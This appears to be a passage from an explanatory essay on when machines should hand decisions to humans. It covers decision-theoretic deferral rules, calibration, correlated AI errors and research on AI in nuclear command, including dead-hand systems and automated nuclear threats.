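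Human judgment may also deteriorate as machines take over decisions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgment by exercising it, and that habitual reliance on machines deprives them of practice. They also fear that widespread use of similar AI systems would leave forces with too little variety of thought to recognise deception or surprise. If they are right, an officer who takes over from a failed machine in ten years may have worse judgment than one tested against it today.

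### When to hand a decision over

A machine need not make every decision or none. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an item, and the same reasoning gives a rule for handing over a decision. The machine should act only if

probability of error × loss from an error < cost of deferring

If an error causes a loss of 100 and deferring causes a loss of 10, the machine should act when its probability of error is below 10 percent. At 4 percent, acting has an expected loss of 4, which is less than the loss from deferring. At 15 percent, the expected loss is 15, so the machine should defer.

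The cost of deferring has to include the errors of whoever takes over. Suppose the delay costs 4 and the person who then decides is wrong 6 percent of the time. Deferring costs 4 + 0.06 × 100 = 10, as in the example. More generally, if the person's probability of error is *h*, the cost of delay is *d* and the loss is *L*, the machine should act when its own probability of error is below

*h* + *d*/*L*

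If the loss rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit drops only from 10 percent to 6.04 percent. As the stakes grow, the delay matters less, and the choice depends increasingly on whether the machine or the human is less likely to be wrong. So a large possible harm is not by itself a reason against letting the machine decide alone.

The calculation changes if the machine has a safe fallback, such as pausing. Suppose a pause loses 10 but prevents a loss of 10,000. The machine should then act only if its probability of error is below 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for a trading system that can stop for five seconds than for a missile battery, where holding fire may let a real missile through. For the battery, supporters of the machine are right to ask how well the crew would do.

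### What the machine's confidence would have to mean

A machine can defer whenever its expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from deferring, but this rule works only if it estimates its probability of error accurately. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, and each error loses 100 while each deferral loses 10. In 980 of them, its chance of error is 1 percent. It always gets the other 20 wrong, but it estimates a 1 percent chance of error there too. It therefore never defers, and its expected loss is 980 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,980. If it had estimated its chance of error correctly in those 20 cases, it would have deferred, and the expected loss would have been 980 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 1,180.

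Adjusting the machine's confidence to match its overall record does not solve this. The machine is wrong in about 30 of the 1,000 decisions, so an engineer could make it report a 3 percent chance of error every time. Its stated confidence would then match its accuracy on average, which is the usual meaning of calibration. But 3 percent is below the 10 percent limit, so the machine would make the same decisions and lose the same 2,980.

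The rule works only if the machine's confidence is accurate within each kind of case, at least where a more accurate figure would change the decision. It also has to stay accurate when the mix of cases changes. If an opponent arranged for half the decisions to be of the bad kind, the machine would be wrong about half the time while still reporting a 3 percent chance of error.

Asking a second model does not reliably identify wrong decisions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it, so checking for low confidence would not have revealed the error. The sample was small and some of the questions may have been faulty, so the result is more a warning than an estimate of how often such errors occur.

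Checking the machine's confidence takes data. To be 95 percent sure that its error rate on some kind of case is below 10 percent, testers need 29 such cases without an error, and to be equally sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000. The test cases must also resemble the real ones. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a main obstacle to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. There have been few nuclear crises, so nobody can assemble 3,000 real cases for a launch decision, or even 29 close matches.

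### Nuclear decisions

Some analysts want a more automatic nuclear response. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand", a system to guarantee retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. Supporters of such systems worry that newer weapons leave too little time for a human response.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe how it reportedly works. Once leaders activate it, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they find any, the system waits for a signal from senior commanders, and if none comes, it passes the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer. The best argument for such a system is that it would give leaders more time to think, because they have less reason to rush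 the order to retaliate if they know retaliation is certain. But if the sensors and communications failed together, the system could give a junior officer the authority to launch when no attack had occurred.

Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out dead hands explicitly and rely instead on forces that can survive a first strike. They see a place for AI in early warning, but ask whether this should require two independent AI systems with different algorithms and training data, much as the United States already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack.

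How much a second system would help depends on how often its errors coincide with the first one's. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, this will happen about once in five and a half years. The evidence on shared errors suggests that the second system should use different physical evidence, as radar does when it checks a satellite, and not just different software.

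They also care about how a machine words its findings. A program that detects a missile being fueled could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first describes what it detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information, while the second is a conclusion that may be wrong. In an update two years later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They saw modest progress on human control, including the joint position that the United States and China took in 2024.

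Slovic and Lin have less faith in human control. They think AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, because it shapes the information that reaches leaders and can deliver it faster than they can absorb it. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads more into the movement than the facts support. A year earlier, in the slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asked what keeping a human "in the loop" means if a president's only information comes from screens that a language model controls.

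Slovic and Lin argue that more accurate AI would not be enough, because the participants in the survey had accurate casualty figures and still gave them too little weight. They therefore want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. Depp and Scharre also warn that people trust machines too much, but they count on human judgment to supply the context that a machine lacks. Slovic and Lin regard that judgment as one of the main sources of danger. If they are right, a treaty that reserves the launch decision for a person would leave much of the risk, even if every country obeyed it.

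In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) raise a different concern, that a government might automate its weapons to make a threat believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is usually irrational, so the other side may assume that a human leader is bluffing, but it cannot assume that of a computer that will launch regardless.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports experiments in which British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automatic version raised the estimated chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly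 opposed to defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent.

The effect on opposition was not statistically significant in a second public sample of about 1,060 people, who read a milder description of the computer's role. In a third study, 117 members of Parliament put the chance of a strike at about 39 percent in both versions, but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer as with a person. The results are too mixed to show that automation would reliably win a confrontation, and Schwartz and Horowitz strongly advise against using it. A government may still be tempted by a tactic that works only some of the time.

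None of these writers argues that a machine should decide on a launch, though some respond to advocates of a dead hand, who do. They disagree about where the danger comes from and partly about what governments will do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz think the temptation to automate is real.

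Their argument also shows a limit of the case against trusting fast machines. Evidence of systematic errors should persuade governments to keep a person in charge if they want to avoid errors, but a government that uses automation to frighten an opponent has a different aim. In the first public study, participants thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely under the automatic system, and fear of an accident gives an opponent another reason to back down. Such a government might even gain from removing the override that would let a person stop a mistaken launch.
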